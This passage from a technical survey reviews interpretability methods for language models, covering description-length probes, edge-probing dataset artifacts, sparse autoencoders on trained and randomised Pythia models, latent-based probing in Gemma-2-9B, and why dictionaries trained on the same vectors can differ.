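$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

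where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_1$ is the size of the first block, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that finds a general pattern after a few examples gives a short code. One that has to memorise keeps paying for new words.

This table shows results for part of speech in ELMo, using a network with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

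| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the real labels take far fewer bits to encode. Code length therefore reveals a pattern that accuracy does not. For part of speech, layer 1 scores better than layer 2 on code length but worse on selectivity (5.6 against 7.9).

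Code length suits questions about depth better than accuracy does, because it measures how easily a probe can extract a property and doesn't give a layer a better score for losing word identity. Voita and Titov also found that code length was stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy was not. Recalculating the expected layer from code lengths would show whether the 2019 order depends on using F1.

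### No layer adds information

Pimentel and colleagues also object to comparing layers by how much information they contain, because no layer can contain more information about a label than the sentence does. The same limit applies to a sparse autoencoder, which computes its latents from the layer:

$$I(y; z_\ell) \le I(y; h_\ell) \le I(y; x)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable carries about another. The label is $y$, the sentence is $x$, $h_\ell$ stands for all the token vectors at layer $\ell$, and $z_\ell$ for their latents.

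A rising probe curve therefore shows only that a property has become easier to read from the vectors the probe receives. How easy it is to read depends on the type of probe, so any curve over depth reflects both the layers and the probe.

A dictionary can make a property easier to read, but it can't restore information the layer has lost. It can also lose more, as in the Llama study by Bondielli and colleagues, where a probe on raw vectors was more accurate than one on latents.

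### Test sets that reward memorising

Untrained encoders often score surprisingly well on edge-probing tasks. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute much of this to the many test items that also occur in the training data. They removed the items that a probe could solve by memorising and compared trained and untrained BERT-base on the rest, using top-layer vectors.

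The table covers the datasets behind the eight tasks of Tenney and colleagues. The accuracies come from a probe with one hidden layer.

| Task | Expected layer (BERT-large) | Solvable by memorising | Trained BERT on the rest | Untrained BERT on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.4 | 98.1% | 83.0 | 28.0 |
| Constituents | 3.8 | 45.0% | 70.6 | 49.0 |
| Entities | 4.6 | 70.5% | 84.6 | 38.5 |
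| Dependencies | 5.7 | 38.0% | 80.6 | 42.4 |
| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 32.1% | 80.3 | 51.1 |
| Relations | 9.4 | 3.4% | 65.0 | 26.0 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 36.6% | 85.9 | 73.1 |
| Proto-roles | 9.9 | 5.2% | 82.0 | 63.7 |

(Proto-role scores are F1. The coreference scores come from a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, because 78% of the original pairs are negative.)

Before filtering, part-of-speech scores were about 97 for trained BERT and 80 for untrained BERT, calculated from the published drops. After filtering, they were 83 and 28, so the gap grew from 17 points to 55. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that ordinary probes can separate trained from untrained encoders if the test items are suitable, and that description-length probes may be unnecessary for large datasets.

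The filter may partly guarantee this result for part of speech. By their definition, 98.1% of the test words had only one tag in training. That figure is hard to reconcile with Tenney and colleagues' probe, which tagged only about 88% of words correctly from the word alone. The filter may instead have removed every test word that occurred in training with the same tag. The remaining words would be those absent from training and those that appeared there only with other tags. A classifier that only memorised training tags would always get the second group wrong.

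The share of memorisable items also falls as the expected layer rises (r ≈ −0.82, calculated from the table), but memorising can't easily explain the 2019 order directly. More likely, both measures reflect how much a label depends on context. Dataset size also affects the share, because a small training set contains fewer of the test items. Relations and proto-roles have the smallest training sets.

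Two harder tests gave less reassuring results. In the first, the probe must decide whether two words are grammatically linked, whereas in the edge-probing task it only has to identify the type of link. On the Penn Treebank, a linear probe scored 64.5 with trained BERT and 63.1 with untrained BERT. In the second test, which uses pronouns chosen to be difficult, a linear probe scored 48.4 with trained BERT and 49.7 with untrained BERT, while a nonlinear probe scored 59.9 with trained BERT and 49.7 with untrained BERT. The pronoun dataset has only 1,787 training items, but the result is a reason not to treat the high coreference scores on OntoNotes as evidence that BERT resolves pronouns in general.

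All of these tests used the top layer, so they can't confirm or refute a claim about the order of layers. Repeating them at every layer would take little effort and would provide a check on the 2019 curves.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each of several Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They covered every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B.

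| Version | Layers | Starting vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Before training | Original random weights | Original random weights |
| Fully randomised | Random weights, scaled like the trained ones | Random, scaled like the trained ones |
| Layers randomised | Random weights, scaled like the trained ones | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | New random vector each time a token occurs |

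Llama-3.1-70B described 100 latents per dictionary, basing each description on the passages that activated the latent most. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the latent. The scores for the trained and randomised networks were much closer to each other than to those for the noise control. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. In the three smallest models, the description scores fell with depth whether or not the network had been trained, so such a decline doesn't necessarily reflect learned processing.

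A possible explanation is that random layers preserve structure already present in the words. If a vector is $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are active, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change, but the same few entries are still active, and a sparse autoencoder can find them again. In small-scale experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

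Their examples show how sorting latents by description can mislead. In a Pythia-6.9B with random layers, the top examples for one latent in layer 12 all involved the word "small", but the automatic description was about adjectives of size. A latent in layer 24 was active on "tasks", and its description mentioned responsibilities and jobs. A reader could mistake these for semantic features in the middle and upper layers, even though those layers were untrained.

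A simpler measure did distinguish the networks. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, its token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the average entropy rose with depth, while in randomised models it tended to stay low. This is good evidence that training produces latents that are less tied to single words in later layers, but it doesn't show that those latents represent syntax, meaning or discourse. High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, since the noise control had high entropy throughout.

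Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found that randomising a model's weights made latents much less interpretable, so the result may depend on the model and the scoring method. Heap and colleagues also limit their claim to average scores and don't deny that dictionaries can capture learned features. Lamsiyah and colleagues interpret the result in the same way.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related test in which the language model is trained but the dictionary's directions or activation patterns are random. These dictionaries scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Good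 reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right units. Small differences in benchmark scores are also unreliable. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that two metrics in a standard test suite shouldn't be used at their usual settings, and that the others vary more than expected when rerun on the same dictionary.

### Probes on latents against ordinary probes

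If a dictionary separates a model's features cleanly, a probe should need fewer examples to learn a property from latents than from raw vectors. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with methods that used the raw vectors, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

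They compared a researcher who could choose from all these methods with one who couldn't use latents. Both chose the method that did best on validation data and were judged only on the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher who could use latents chose them for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Latents gave no consistent advantage with few examples, unequal classes or wrong labels either.

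One apparent success of the latent probe depended on a weak comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave it each latent's highest activation over the whole text, it beat the ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of the datasets, up from 2.2%. Its share of wins fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

The study also shows that a latent can fit a dataset without representing the intended property. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. On French translations it scored 0.64, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Another seemed to distinguish AI-written from human text, but it was mainly active on punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often.

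Results were more encouraging on a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not, where one latent was active on ungrammatical text. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. This is probably because the researchers used the labels only to select the latent, so it couldn't fit errors in individual labels. But logistic regression also identified many of the wrong labels, and the two methods were about equally accurate over all sentences.

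The study shows that replacing raw vectors with latents doesn't fix a probe's faults. It doesn't test the pipeline, because most of these datasets concern topics and facts, and the main results come from one layer.

### Different dictionaries from the same vectors

Another problem is that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). This can happen because training starts from random weights and several dictionaries can fit the same vectors equally well.

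In this invented example, "dog" and "cat" have the vectors $a$ and $b$, and the plural adds a direction $p$. Dictionary A has the directions $a$, $b$ and $p$. Dictionary B has $a+p$, $b+p$ and $-p$.

| Word | Vector | Active in dictionary A | Active in dictionary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | $a$ | $a$ | $a+p$ and $-p$ |
| dogs | $a+p$ | $a$ and $p$ | $a+p$ |
| cat | $b$ | $b$ | $b+p$ and $-p$ |
| cats | $b+p$ | $b$ and $p$ | $b+p$ |

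Both dictionaries reconstruct every word exactly, with three latents and an average of 1.5 active per word. But A has a latent for the plural and B has one for the singular. If singular nouns are more common in the text, A needs fewer active latents on average, so training should favour it. This could be one reason why Solinsky and Pakhomov found almost only plural latents, regardless of which form is the default in the model.

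Two layers' dictionaries may therefore differ only because they came from separate training runs. To rule this out, researchers would have to train several dictionaries per layer and check whether dictionaries from different layers differ more than dictionaries from the same layer. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that even a latent that recurs in every run could have the wrong description.

Training settings also affect feature recovery. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data in which raising the number of active latents from 20 to 50 cut the share of recovered features from 98.4% to 23.4%.

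The training objective can change the balance between syntax and semantics. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that ordinary dictionaries favour local patterns because they treat every token separately. They list more than 50 latents for the word "the" in one public dictionary. Their alternative reserves 20% of the latents for information that should change slowly over a text. An extra loss term pushes these latents towards similar activations on neighbouring tokens and different activations in unrelated texts.

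The dictionaries were tested on exam questions. Each token was labeled with the subject of its question for semantics, the question it came from for context, and its part of speech for syntax. The new design made semantics and context much easier to read from the latents than two standard designs did, with little or no loss for syntax.

Variants of the new design changed the balance further. The table shows how the accuracy of probes on five latents changed at layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

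| Change to the training | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Reserve 50% of the latents, not 20% | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Reward similarity only, without contrasting unrelated texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Every row used the same vectors from the language model, so changing the dictionary alone can shift the syntax score by 10 points. Researchers who compare layers therefore need to use the same objective and settings throughout, and even then the results reflect what that objective favours. "Semantics" here also means the topic of a text, which is very different from the semantic roles in the 2019 experiment.

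### Which faults return

Matching latents to linguistic labels means training or selecting a classifier on labelled examples, even if the classifier is a single latent. The last column of the table covers this combined method.

| Fault | Probes | Dictionaries | Latents matched to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers choose the labels | Yes | Not in training, though naming the latents brings in expectations | Returns |
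| Memorised words can look like grammar | Yes | No labels to memorise, but single-word latents can get broad descriptions | Returns |
| Readable information may be unused | Yes, as the removal experiments on BERT found | Yes, a latent can be active without affecting the output | Remains |
| Results depend on the dataset | Yes, on the labelled examples | Yes, on the training text and the passages used for naming | Both kinds of dependence |
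| Results depend on training choices | Yes, especially on the probe's size and amount of data | Yes, on the random start, dictionary size, sparsity and objective | Both kinds of dependence |
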